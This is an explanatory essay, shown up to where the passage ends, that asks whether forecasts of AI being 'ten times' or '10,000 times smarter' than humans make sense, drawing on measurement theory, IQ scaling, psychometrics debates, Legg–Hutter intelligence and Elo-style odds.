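# What it means for an intelligence to be ten times more capable than humans

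## The claim and the concepts needed to judge it

Forecasters often predict that a future AI will be ten times, or a thousand times, as intelligent as a human. People borrow this language from quantities such as length and money, which can be multiplied, but it is much less clear that intelligence is that kind of quantity.

Masayoshi Son, the founder and chief executive of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, has made more of these claims than almost anyone. At a company conference in Tokyo in October 2023, he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in almost all areas, would arrive within ten years. Quartz quoted him as saying that AGI would "surpass the total intelligence of humankind by 10 times". He also predicted that within twenty years there would be artificial super intelligence (ASI), exceeding human intelligence by a factor of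 10,000.

According to Quartz, he told SoftBank's shareholders in June 2024 that AGI would now be one to ten times smarter than humans and was three to five years away, and that ASI would still be 10,000 times smarter but would arrive sooner, within a decade.

The two forecasts for AGI are very different despite their similar wording. Suppose that each of the world's roughly eight billion people counts as one unit of intelligence and that the units add up. AGI in the 2023 forecast is then 80 billion units. If "humans" in the 2024 forecast means one person, AGI in that forecast is between one and ten units, or 8 billion to 80 billion times smaller. Even the ASI in the 2024 forecast, at 10,000 units, is eight million times smaller than the AGI in the 2023 forecast.

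Son (2024) wrote in his letter to shareholders, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, that AGI would be only as great as any human genius. He was comparing it with one person, so he can't have meant humanity as a whole both times. Either he cut his forecast several-billionfold in eight months or, as seems far more likely, the numbers were never measurements.

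### What the claim leaves open

Any claim of this form needs a comparison group, and Son's varies, at least in journalists' reports. AI News (2024) took the June speech to describe an AGI up to ten times more capable than an average person. Daniel (2024), in *SoftBank's billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*, reported the factor of 10,000 as relative to the most intelligent person on the planet. An average person, the best living expert, a well-run organisation and the whole of humanity are very different standards. A system could outperform an average person at nearly everything and still be less capable than a hospital or an engineering firm. Some definitions of superintelligence don't use multiples. Google DeepMind's, for example, is based on whether a system outperforms every human.

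The claim also needs a range of tasks. Son was more specific about this in a June 2026 television interview, which Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială* summarised. He expected AI to overtake people in 70 to 80 per cent of fields within the next few years, and in many of those to become ten times better than an ordinary person. This version includes a comparison group and at least a rough set of tasks.

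The claim still has no unit. A translator who is ten times better might make a tenth of the errors, finish in a tenth of the time, or charge a tenth of the price, and the difference would matter to a client. RTÉ reported that in December 2025 Son told South Korea's president that the human brain and a goldfish differ by a factor of 10,000, and that the gap between AI and people would one day be as large. Brain mass, neuron count and performance on some test would each give a different figure. On most tests that people take, a goldfish would score zero, so no ratio could be calculated.

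The Standard's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI' says SoftBank's Son* reports that Son still defined superintelligence as 10,000 times smarter than a human in June 2026. When a podcast host asked him about the number that autumn, he said that AI a thousand times smarter was beyond doubt however one defined it, according to the Chinese account in 华尔街见闻's *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*. This is wrong for some definitions. If intelligence means the share of people whom a system outperforms, the maximum is 100 per cent, so a system that already beats half of them can at most double its score.

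He did once name a unit, IQ. *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (Pressman, 2017) reported his forecast of a computer with an IQ 1,000 times the average human's. Test makers set the average at 100, so that would be an IQ of 100,000, which is meaningless given how IQ tests are constructed.

### When multiplication makes sense

In 1946 the American psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted measurements into types according to what the numbers represent. Measurement theorists have disputed his definitions ever since, but most discussions still start with his types. Apart from labels such as "cat" and "dog", there are three.

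An ordinal scale gives only an order. In a race, for example, the runner in tenth place did not take ten times as long as the winner, and the gap between first and second may be a fraction of a second or a minute. On an interval scale, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. Zero degrees Celsius, for instance, is the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. A ratio scale, such as length or time, has a true zero, so "ten times as much" has a definite meaning.

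A statement makes sense on a given scale if relabeling the scale, in any way that preserves what it records, doesn't change whether the statement is true. The claim that a day at 20°C is twice as hot as a day at 10°C fails this test. In Fahrenheit the same two days are at 68 and 50 degrees, and 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so "twice as hot" describes only the Celsius numbers. Comparisons of differences pass the test. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 15°C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 18 and 9 degrees, still two to one.

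The reason is the added constant in the conversion formula, F = 1.8C + 32. Any interval scale can be relabelled using y = ax + b, with a greater than zero. For two different readings, the new ratio, (ax₁ + b) / (ax₂ + b), equals the old ratio, x₁ / x₂, only if b is zero. Differences between readings don't depend on b, because it cancels in the subtraction. A ratio scale has a fixed zero, so b must be zero, and converting metres to feet takes only multiplication. An ordinal scale permits any relabelling that keeps the order, so places 1, 2 and 3 could become 1, 50 and 51, which changes even the relative sizes of the differences.

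| Scale | Permitted relabelling | A statement that survives | A statement that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Ana finished ahead of Ben | Ana beat Ben by twice as much as Ben beat Carl |
| Interval | y = ax + b, with a > 0 | Monday warmed up twice as much as Tuesday | Monday was twice as hot as Tuesday |
| Ratio | y = ax, with a > 0 | This rope is ten times as long as that one | This rope's length is 10 (with no unit) |

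So "ten times more intelligent" makes sense only if the speaker has a ratio scale in mind. The type of scale depends on the measure, though, and one thing can be measured in several ways. For example, a student's rank in a class is ordinal, but the number of minutes she needs to solve a set problem is on a ratio scale. A claim of "ten times" may therefore make sense even if the best-known measure of intelligence cannot support it.

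Son's phrase about the sum of all human intelligence also requires a rule for adding intelligence. Anyone can check the joint length of two ropes by laying them end to end, but there is no similar way to read off the joint intelligence of two people working together. Son has not said how he would add up even two people, let alone eight billion. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science raised the same difficulty in 1940 about a scale for the loudness of sounds. The committee held that a law relating the intensity of sensations to that of the stimulus was meaningless until someone explained what it meant to add sensations. This went too far, because in the 1960s Gérard Debreu, and separately Duncan Luce and John Tukey, worked out how a quantity can show the structure that addition requires without anyone laying two samples end to end. But that structure has to be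 present in the data, and somebody has to look for it.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms that a superhuman intellect could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, much as people are more intelligent than other animals.

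*Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares speed and quality to two ways of being a better baker, baking a cake faster and baking a better cake. The notes treat it as less clear that a larger number of minds is a separate way of being better, since it may only be a means to speed or quality. They then apply a factor of ten to a small task, finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one would, unless they discover a clever way to divide the work. The notes give no figure for quality, because it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a number.

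"Ten times" has a plain meaning for speed and for headcount, since time and people both have a true zero, but multiplying speed by ten produces quite different results from multiplying headcount by ten. Most people probably picture quality when they hear "ten times smarter", and the number has the least meaning for that form.

Bostrom himself gave a reason to think the distinction may matter less in the end. The forms differ in what he called direct reach, the tasks that each can do for itself, but any one of them could eventually build the others, so their indirect reach is the same. A fast mind, for example, could spend its extra time designing a better one. But building a better mind takes time and equipment, so the distinction still matters for urgent tasks, such as an attack or a defence that has to happen this week.

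Son's ASI is hard to place among the three. His letter describes a network of AGI models that stimulate one another, each as good as a human genius, which sounds collective. On that reading, the 10,000 might be the number of geniuses in conversation, which would give the claim a unit. But he also told shareholders that the models would work together like the neurons of a brain. What a brain can do differs in kind from what its neurons can do, so that comparison points to quality, where the 10,000 has no clear meaning.

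### Intelligence, capability and power

Son also wrote that ASI, with ten thousand times the human wisdom, could cut traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. He converts a ratio of intelligence into an equal ratio of results. That step needs an argument, and it conflates intelligence with results, which are better considered separately.

Intelligence is a general ability to learn and to solve problems across many kinds of task. Capability is performance on one stated task, under stated conditions and with stated tools. Power is the ability to change the world, which depends on thinking but also on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation. A person or machine often has much more of one than of another. A chess program has a superhuman capability but little or no general intelligence. A brilliant surgeon locked out of her hospital is still capable of operating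 but has no power to help the patient inside. A government minister of average intelligence can have the power to close a border.

Traffic accidents illustrate the gap. Suppose, for illustration, that one accident in a hundred has a cause no driver could avoid, such as a falling tree or a tyre that bursts without warning. Flawless driving would then cut accidents a hundredfold and no further, whether the driver was ten times or ten thousand times as intelligent as a person. Reducing accidents further would require felling trees and making better tyres. A bottleneck is a step that limits the whole result, however much the other steps improve. In the same letter, Son warned that a shortage of electricity could be the biggest bottleneck in building ASI.

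### Exploiting a weakness

Bottlenecks matter most for people's greatest fear about a superhuman intelligence, that it might exploit vulnerabilities that already exist in the world. A vulnerability is a weakness in a technical, biological or social system that lets someone cause harm out of proportion to their resources. A walled city that falls to a large army after a year's siege had no vulnerability in this sense, because the attacker needed great resources to take it, but a city with a forgotten, unlocked gate did.

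Knowing about the gate does not take the city, though. An attacker has to get through four steps:

1. finding the weakness, which here means learning that the gate exists and that nobody locks it;
2. preparing the means, such as a party of soldiers small enough to move quietly and large enough to hold a gatehouse;
3. gaining access, which means reaching the gate without a sentry seeing them;
4. acting before others respond, since the garrison will wake up.

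Thinking helps with every step, but with some more than others. The first depends mostly on search and insight. The second and third may require materials, money, physical presence or someone's trust. The fourth is a race, so the attacker's speed matters only relative to the defender's.

A large advantage at one step can add little to the overall chance of success. The chance of completing all four steps is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. If each of these is one half, the whole attempt succeeds one time in sixteen. An attacker who becomes perfect at finding weaknesses doubles that to one in eight. Perfection at three of the four steps raises it to one in two, which is eight times the starting figure. This attacker therefore can't become ten times as likely to succeed without improving at every step.

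But if three of the steps are nearly certain and the remaining one succeeds once in a hundred tries, raising that one to ten in a hundred multiplies the overall chance of success by ten. So the danger added by an advantage in speed, numbers or quality depends on which step was holding attackers back.

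## Why an IQ score cannot be multiplied by ten

On a modern test, an IQ (intelligence quotient) is a position among other people, not an amount of anything. Multiplying the average IQ of 100 by ten therefore doesn't describe an intelligence ten times smarter than the average person, and neither a person nor a machine could get the resulting score of 1,000.

### From answers to a score

Modern tests report a deviation IQ, which shows how a person's test score compares with the scores of people the same age. The scale has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, between 85 and 115.

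Suppose a woman of thirty answers 41 of 60 questions correctly, for a raw score of 41. The test makers have already given the same questions to a norming sample, a group they chose to represent the population, and they find that 84 per cent of the people her age in that sample scored lower than she did. On the normal distribution, or bell curve, the point with 84 per cent of the area to its left is one standard deviation above the mean, so her IQ is 115. In general, IQ = 100 + 15z, where z is the number of standard deviations above the mean.

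Only the raw score is a count, and its ratios depend on which questions the test includes. Someone with 40 correct answers has twice as many as someone with 20. If the test makers add twenty questions that everybody can answer, the same two people score 60 and 40, and the ratio falls from 2 to 1.5 although neither of them has changed. The conversion to a rank then discards the count. If the thirty-year-old had answered 51 questions correctly and still outscored 84 per cent of her age group, her IQ would still be 115.

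An IQ scale's mean of 100 and standard deviation of 15 are conventions. A test maker could use a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 instead, which would change the scores without changing people's positions relative to one another.

| Position | Mean 100, SD 15 | Mean 500, SD 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 70 | 300 |
| At the mean | 100 | 500 |
| One standard deviation above | 115 | 600 |
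| Two standard deviations above | 130 | 700 |

The person in the bottom row scores 1.3 times the average in the first column and 1.4 times the average in the second. Ten times the average is 1,000 in the first column, which is 60 standard deviations above the mean. In the second column it is 5,000, which is 45 standard deviations above the mean and corresponds to an IQ of 775. On a scale with a mean of zero, ten times the average is still zero.

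An IQ of zero doesn't mean an absence of intelligence. It is 6.67 standard deviations below the mean, and in a normal distribution about one person in 76 billion would score that low. The scale also moves with the population. Raw scores rose by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade during the twentieth century, and test makers kept resetting the average to 100. At that rate, a performance that scored 100 against the norms of 1950 would have scored about 85 against those of 2000.

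### When IQ was a quotient

IQ started out as a ratio. In 1905 the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test that gave each child a mental age. A child who passed the tasks that six-year-olds usually pass, but nothing harder, had a mental age of six. Testers later divided mental age by actual age and multiplied by 100, so a five-year-old with a mental age of ten had an IQ of 200.

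The "twice" in that score is a ratio of ages. The girl performs like children twice her age, but it doesn't follow that she is twice as intelligent as her classmates. A five-year-old who is as tall as a typical ten-year-old is only about a quarter taller than other five-year-olds.

The original IQ formula, mental age divided by actual age and multiplied by 100, does in principle allow a score of 1,000. An eighteen-month-old who passed the tasks of a typical fifteen-year-old would have that score, but she would only be about as capable as a fifteen-year-old. The factor of ten describes how fast she has developed. A thirty-year-old would need a mental age of 300, which has no meaning because nobody that old exists for comparison. Performance on such tests stops rising long before thirty, so the formula never suited adults, and test makers abandoned it. Scores above 200 in old record books usually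 come from this formula.

### How rare an IQ of 1,000 would be

On the modern IQ scale, each score corresponds to a rarity under the normal curve. For large z, the share of people more than z standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(−z²/2) / (z√(2π)). At z = 60, this is about one person in 10^784.

Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born. If all of them had taken the test, the top score predicted by the curve would be near 200. Suppose instead that each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a planet with eight billion inhabitants. The top scorer among all those inhabitants would have an IQ of about 400.

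Such figures depend more on the assumed bell curve than on any measurement of minds. If a norming sample contains 200 people of a given age, the best of them marks the top half per cent, an IQ of about 139. Beyond that, test makers assume that abilities keep following the bell curve, and nobody can check this sixty standard deviations above the mean. Tests also have a limited number of questions, and a machine that answers all of them correctly gets the top score in the table, however easy it found them.

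### Ten times rarer

A more charitable reading multiplies the rarity of a score, not the score itself. Half of all people score above 100, so someone ten times rarer is in the top 5 per cent, with an IQ of about 125. A person at the 99th percentile, with an IQ of 135, would have to reach the 99.9th percentile, an IQ of 146, to be ten times rarer. This meaning of "ten times" is coherent, but it adds 25 points to an average score and 11 or 12 to a score at the 99th percentile.

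Treating "times smarter" as "times rarer" also gives results far too small for the claims people make. If "human" means an average person, Son's superintelligence, 10,000 times smarter than a human, would be as rare as one person in 20,000. That is an IQ of about 158, which about 400,000 people alive today would match or exceed.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) examined a more careful version of this idea in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*. They started with scales for 18 kinds of ability and knowledge. Each step up a scale was meant to mark questions that only a tenth as many people in the world could answer. To check the steps, they took questions with known human success rates from school and reasoning tests and had language models estimate how the whole world would do. The effect of a step differed greatly between abilities. One step made success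 about 32 times rarer for handling a large volume of material, 17 times rarer for attention and 5 times rarer for knowledge, but made almost no difference for comprehension.

These estimates are rough. When the language models predicted a full group's results from a subgroup's on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, their predictions were off by 12 to 16 percentage points on average. But the estimates would have to be off by much more than that for "ten times rarer" to be the same-sized step in every ability.

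Applying rarity to a machine creates a different problem, because the machine doesn't belong to the population. If it beats all eight billion people, the most anyone can conclude is that its performance is rarer than one in eight billion, whether it won narrowly or by an enormous margin. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than anyone who has ever lived, so its performance is unboundedly rare by human standards, but that doesn't make it clever. Rarity also depends on how many copies of a machine are counted. If a company ran ten million copies of a model and the test makers counted them all as test-takers, each copy's IQ would fall, even though no copy had become worse at anything.

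A rare IQ score is informative about a person because human abilities tend to go together. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in seemingly unrelated ones, and he inferred that they drew on a general ability. Someone who is exceptional at pattern puzzles is therefore probably good at many other things. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that this is a correlation within one species. Language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that these scores are no evidence of equally broad abilities outside the tests.

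### Whether IQ points are equal steps

Even if dividing one IQ by another is meaningless, subtracting them might still be legitimate. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 115 to 130 are equal in standard deviations, because test makers scale the scores to follow a normal curve. People routinely treat the two steps as equal, but psychologists have argued for decades about whether they are equal in ability.

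People's ranks on an IQ test don't determine which IQ counts as ten times the average. Suppose a test maker kept everyone's rank but made the score double with each standard deviation, so that people now at 85, 100, 115 and 130 got ½, 1, 2 and 4. Ten times the average would then correspond to an IQ of 150. If the score tripled with each standard deviation, it would correspond to 131, and if it rose tenfold, to 115. A test maker can give "ten times" almost any meaning by changing the scale, and people's answers on the test provide no reason to prefer one.

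In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (2008), the psychologist Joel Michell argued that psychometricians, who design and analyse psychological tests, have avoided this problem by assuming that abilities are quantities. He knew of no research programme devoted to testing that assumption. An ability could instead be only ordinal.

Michell also traced how test scores came to be called interval scales. Stevens's scheme allows linear relabelling of interval scales. Because testers routinely relabelled their scores linearly, influential textbooks concluded that the scores must form an interval scale. Michell objects that this is backwards, because the structure of the thing measured has to determine which relabellings are allowed. He's surely right, because by the textbooks' reasoning a race official could turn finishing places into an interval scale by adding five to each.

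There is a way to look for the missing structure, and it comes from the work of Luce and Tukey in the 1960s on when quantities add. Suppose Ann does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 1, and Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 2. If performance depends on a person's ability plus a question's easiness, then Ann must do at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 1. To see why, write the two observations as inequalities and add them:

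A + e₂ ≥ B + e₁

B + e₃ ≥ C + e₂

Ben's ability and the easiness of question 2 appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves A + e₃ ≥ C + e₁. Mathematicians call this condition double cancellation. If a set of answers violates it, no choice of ability and easiness values will give sums in the same order as the results.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied to an earlier version of Michell's criticism and conceded a good part of it. They agreed that it applies to classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over an endless series of repeated tests. Nobody can run that series, so no data can contradict the theory. But they held that item response theory, which tries to predict individual answers, is different. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a person with ability θ correctly answers a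 question of difficulty β:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

When ability equals difficulty, the person has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent, and two units raise it to 88 per cent. Since only the difference between θ and β matters, the model has the additive structure that double cancellation requires, with allowance for chance errors. Borsboom and Mellenbergh noted that researchers regularly test such models and reject those that fit badly. They admitted that no such test isolates the claim that ability is a quantity. The result also depends on whether a single ability explains the answers and whether the curve has the right shape, but scientists can rarely test one assumption at a time.

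Michell answered in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004) that he was accusing psychometricians, not their models. Four years later he made the more damaging point that test makers usually discard questions that fit a model badly, so a good fit may reflect their selection of questions rather than the structure of the ability. He wrote that with enough effort they could assemble questions to fit any model.

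*In Pursuit of Rasch Measurement*, a discussion of Michell's argument, objects that with enough data every proposed measure would fail the stricter test, the cancellation conditions, because no real behaviour depends on exactly one trait. Yet a more lenient test accepts any measure that its makers have already adjusted to fit.

There may be an intermediate position between the two camps. In *On Measurement Scales*, Larroulet Philippi (2021) asked whether some scales are neither ordinal nor interval. For instance, someone could be confident that the gap in ability between IQ 70 and 130 is bigger than the gap between 130 and 131 without believing that it is exactly sixty times as big. Michell has moved the other way. *Psychology as a Natural Science* quotes him in 2012 as thinking that the attributes psychometricians study are most plausibly "merely ordinal".

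Michell has the stronger argument about IQ. The best defence of psychometrics applies to abilities measured in Rasch units, and IQ scores, which test makers derive from ranks and a normal curve, are not in those units. But even if the psychometricians were entirely right, an IQ of 1,000 would not mean ten times the intelligence of an IQ of 100. The zero for ability is arbitrary in the Rasch model too, since adding five to everyone's ability and to every question's difficulty changes none of the model's predictions. If Michell is right, the claim that AI will be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees is also meaningless, because it compares two differences, which a merely ordinal scale does not allow.

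### One quantity or many

Another objection is that intelligence is not a single thing that can be measured. The technology writer Kevin Kelly made this case in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his site The Technium. He called "smarter than humans" meaningless because intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Nobody has a scientific way to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence.

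Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the objection more precise. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no uniquely correct way to list and weight them. They write that one reasonable model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another about equally plausible model would give a very different figure.

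In this invented example, a machine and a person each get a score out of 100 on three kinds of task, and two examiners weight the tasks differently.

| | Machine | Person | Weight, examiner X | Weight, examiner Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 95 | 40 | 50% | 20% |
| Summarising documents | 90 | 60 | 30% | 20% |
| Handling unfamiliar objects | 10 | 90 | 20% | 60% |
| **Overall for X** | **76.5** | **56** | | |
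| **Overall for Y** | **43** | **74** | | |

Examiner X finds the machine about 1.4 times as intelligent as the person, and examiner Y finds it about 0.6 times as intelligent. Neither has made a mistake. Changing the weights can produce any ratio from 0.11, the machine's result on handling objects relative to the person's, to 2.4, its result on mathematics, but none outside that range. To score ten times as high overall, the machine would therefore have to score at least ten times as high on one of the components, and the person's scores on these tests are too high to allow that.

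Kelly's conclusion is still too strong. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares intelligence to playing center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league center fielder is much better than the reply's author at all of these, so "better center fielder" has a clear meaning even though the job takes several skills. A system that beat people at every kind of thinking would be smarter than people in the same sense. One commenter objected that everyone knows the component skills of center field, whereas nobody has an agreed list for intelligence. The objection is fair, but it matters much less if the system beats people at every skill on every proposed list.

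Kelly and the Princeton writer disagree mainly about whether such a system can exist. Kelly thought it couldn't, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind for everything can't match specialised ones. But such a system only has to beat people, not every specialised machine. And trade-offs matter most when resources are fixed. An adult, for example, is better than a toddler at nearly everything because the adult has a more developed brain and more experience. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI is built differently from a brain. That forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

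A machine that outscores a person in every ability ranks higher under any weighting, but the size of its lead still depends on the weights. If the machine in the table scored 92 at handling objects, its overall score could be anywhere from 1.02 to 2.4 times the person's. The multiple is the same under every weighting only if the machine leads by the same factor in every ability.

### A score over every possible task

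Perhaps the weights could come from a principle instead of an examiner's taste. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, proposed a score of this kind. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent here is anything that acts, such as a person or a program. An environment is any situation that a computer could in principle simulate, from noughts and crosses to a complicated world, and it sends the agent observations and rewards. The intelligence of an agent π is then

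Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter allow no environment to pay out more than 1. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on a chosen reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count for most.

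They justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Almost everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but an IQ test would mark 58 wrong.

An example with only three environments shows how the sum works. If their shortest programs take 2, 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Someone who collects rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 in them scores 0.225 + 0.075 + 0.006, or about 0.31. A perfect agent would collect a reward of 1 in each and score about 0.41, which is the highest possible score and about 1.3 times the first.

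The full measure has a ceiling too. Legg and Hutter use a type of computer on which no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid program. If a coin flip decides each bit, the chance of producing a particular program of n bits is 2^(−n). No sequence of flips can start with two different valid programs, since one would then be the beginning of the other, so the chances of all the programs add up to at most 1. An environment's weight is the chance of producing its shortest program, so the weights also add up to at most 1. Since no reward total exceeds 1, no score can exceed 1 either.

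An AI could therefore have ten times the human score only if humans score 0.1 or less. Nobody knows whether they do, because no procedure can calculate K for every environment, and Legg and Hutter say it is hard to tell how well a person would do in the more complex ones. But they expect people to cope with extremely simple environments, which carry the most weight, so humans may already score close to the maximum.

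The weights also make the score a poor guide to what people usually mean by "smarter". An environment that takes 100 bits to specify has a weight below 10^−30. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, would score very low, because chess adds almost nothing to the sum. The same is true of any other single complex task, so a system could surpass every human surgeon and molecular biologist at their work and barely raise its score.

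The weights are also partly a matter of taste, because someone has to pick the reference computer, and a different one can lengthen or shorten the programs. A change of ten bits alters an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that this can change how agents compare with one another, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference computer is simple. If everyone agreed on a computer, "ten times the human score" would have a definite meaning, but nobody could calculate it.

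## Scales on which "ten times" has a definite meaning

Some properties of an AI system have a true zero, so "ten times as much" has a definite meaning for them. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives training time, energy consumption and parameter count as examples. A model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is ten times as large, but it may be no better at drafting a contract. For "ten times more capable" to have a definite meaning, we need a ratio scale for what a system can do. There are at least four candidates: its odds of success, the difficulty of the problems it can solve, the length of the tasks it can finish, and the number of people who would match it.

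### Odds of success

Odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a person with an 80 per cent chance of passing a test has odds of 4 to 1. Odds have no upper limit, unlike probabilities, which stop at 100 per cent.

In the Rasch model, a person's odds of answering a question correctly depend only on the gap between ability θ and difficulty β:

odds = e^(θ − β) = e^θ / e^β

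If we call e^θ the person's strength, someone with ten times the strength has ten times the odds of answering any question correctly, however hard it is. Ratios of strength are meaningful even though the zero of the ability scale is arbitrary, which rules out ratios of ability itself. Adding five to every ability, for example, multiplies every strength by about 148 and leaves the ratios between strengths unchanged.

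| Chance before | Odds before | Ten times the odds | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9.2% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 990 to 1 | 99.9% |

Multiplying the odds of success by ten produces about nine times as many successes when success is unlikely. For someone who rarely fails, it cuts failures to a tenth, which is what a client might want from a translator who is ten times better.

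The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry described the same arrangement for contests in 1952. If two players have strengths s₁ and s₂, the first beats the second with probability s₁ / (s₁ + s₂), so the odds are s₁ / s₂. The Elo ratings that chess federations use are logarithms of these strengths:

rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + a constant

Ten times the strength is therefore 400 points. A player with that advantage would expect to average 10/11 of a point per game, or 91 per cent, compared with half a point against an equal, counting a draw as half. A factor of 10,000, the number in Son's forecasts, is 1,600 points, roughly the gap between a weak club player and the best human players.

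The Bradley-Terry model can be tested against results. If Ana's odds against Ben are 2 to 1 and Ben's against Carl are 3 to 1, the model predicts that Ana's odds against Carl are 6 to 1, an 86 per cent chance of winning. If Carl wins half of his games against Ana, no set of strengths for the three players fits the results. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case of this failure, since each choice always beats one of the other two and always loses to the other.

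A deeper problem is that the ratio between two people's odds of success can depend on a question's slope, which controls how quickly success rises with ability. The Rasch model uses the same slope for every question, but a common alternative gives each question its own slope a, so that the odds become e^(a(θ − β)). If two people's abilities differ by 2.3 units, the stronger one has ten times the odds on a question with a slope of 1, a hundred times on one with a slope of 2, and about three times on one with a slope of ½.

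Even with a common slope, the ratio between two people's strengths is not determined unless the unit of ability is fixed. Perrier classes a capability score from item response theory as an interval scale, so its unit and its zero point are both arbitrary. If we double all the abilities and difficulties and halve the slope, every prediction stays the same but every strength is squared, so a person who was ten times as strong as another becomes a hundred times as strong.

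In chess, how many times stronger one player is than another depends on whether one counts games or matches. Suppose a player wins 60 per cent of her games against a rival, with no draws. Her odds of winning a single game are 1.5 to 1, but her odds of winning a 43-game match, which goes to whoever wins more games, are about 10 to 1. "Ten times the odds" has a definite meaning once the speaker names the task, but there is no reason to expect the same multiple on a different task.

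Taking a logarithm also changes how progress looks. Suppose a chess program starts level with a reference player and gains 50 Elo points a year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI that improves AI, uses chess to show that the apparent rate of progress depends on the measure. The same improvement in chess programs is steady in Elo points, exponential in odds, and almost flat in expected score. Papers sometimes report that chess programs are improving only linearly, in contrast to other fields, but they could equally have reported exponential improvement from the same games. Overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, and Ord finds little discussion of which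 measure is the natural one, or whether any is.

He does point out that growth to infinity by a certain date would appear on either scale. If a program's odds would go to infinity by then, so would its Elo rating, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But whether growth is exponential, or faster than exponential, depends on the scale. Anyone who says that AI will get ten times better every few years is therefore making a claim about a particular measure, usually without naming it.

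### Bits of search

Odds depend on who the opponents are or which questions are on the test. A scale could instead be based on how hard the problems are, if that could be measured without seeing who solves them. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, proposed a way to do this for problems in which the solver has to find the rule behind a sequence. Such rules can be very hard to find but easy to check.

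The scale comes from the computer scientist Leonid Levin's work on brute-force search. Imagine running every possible program, with short ones getting more of the running time, until one of them prints the right sequence. There are twice as many possible strings of eleven bits as of ten, so each extra bit in the program doubles the search. If the successful program is ℓ bits long and takes τ steps to run, the search takes at most about 2^ℓ × τ steps. The base-2 logarithm of that number is

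Kt = ℓ + log₂ τ

where the program is whichever one makes the sum smallest. Kt is a number of bits, and each additional bit means twice as much searching.

Hernández-Orallo's test, C-test ONE, uses a language model as the computer and descriptions in ordinary language as the programs. The main version uses Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model. The size of a description in bits depends on the probability that Qwen3-14B assigns to it given the start of the sequence. A phrase with a probability of 1 in 1,024 counts as ten bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. The running time τ is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes to work out the continuation.

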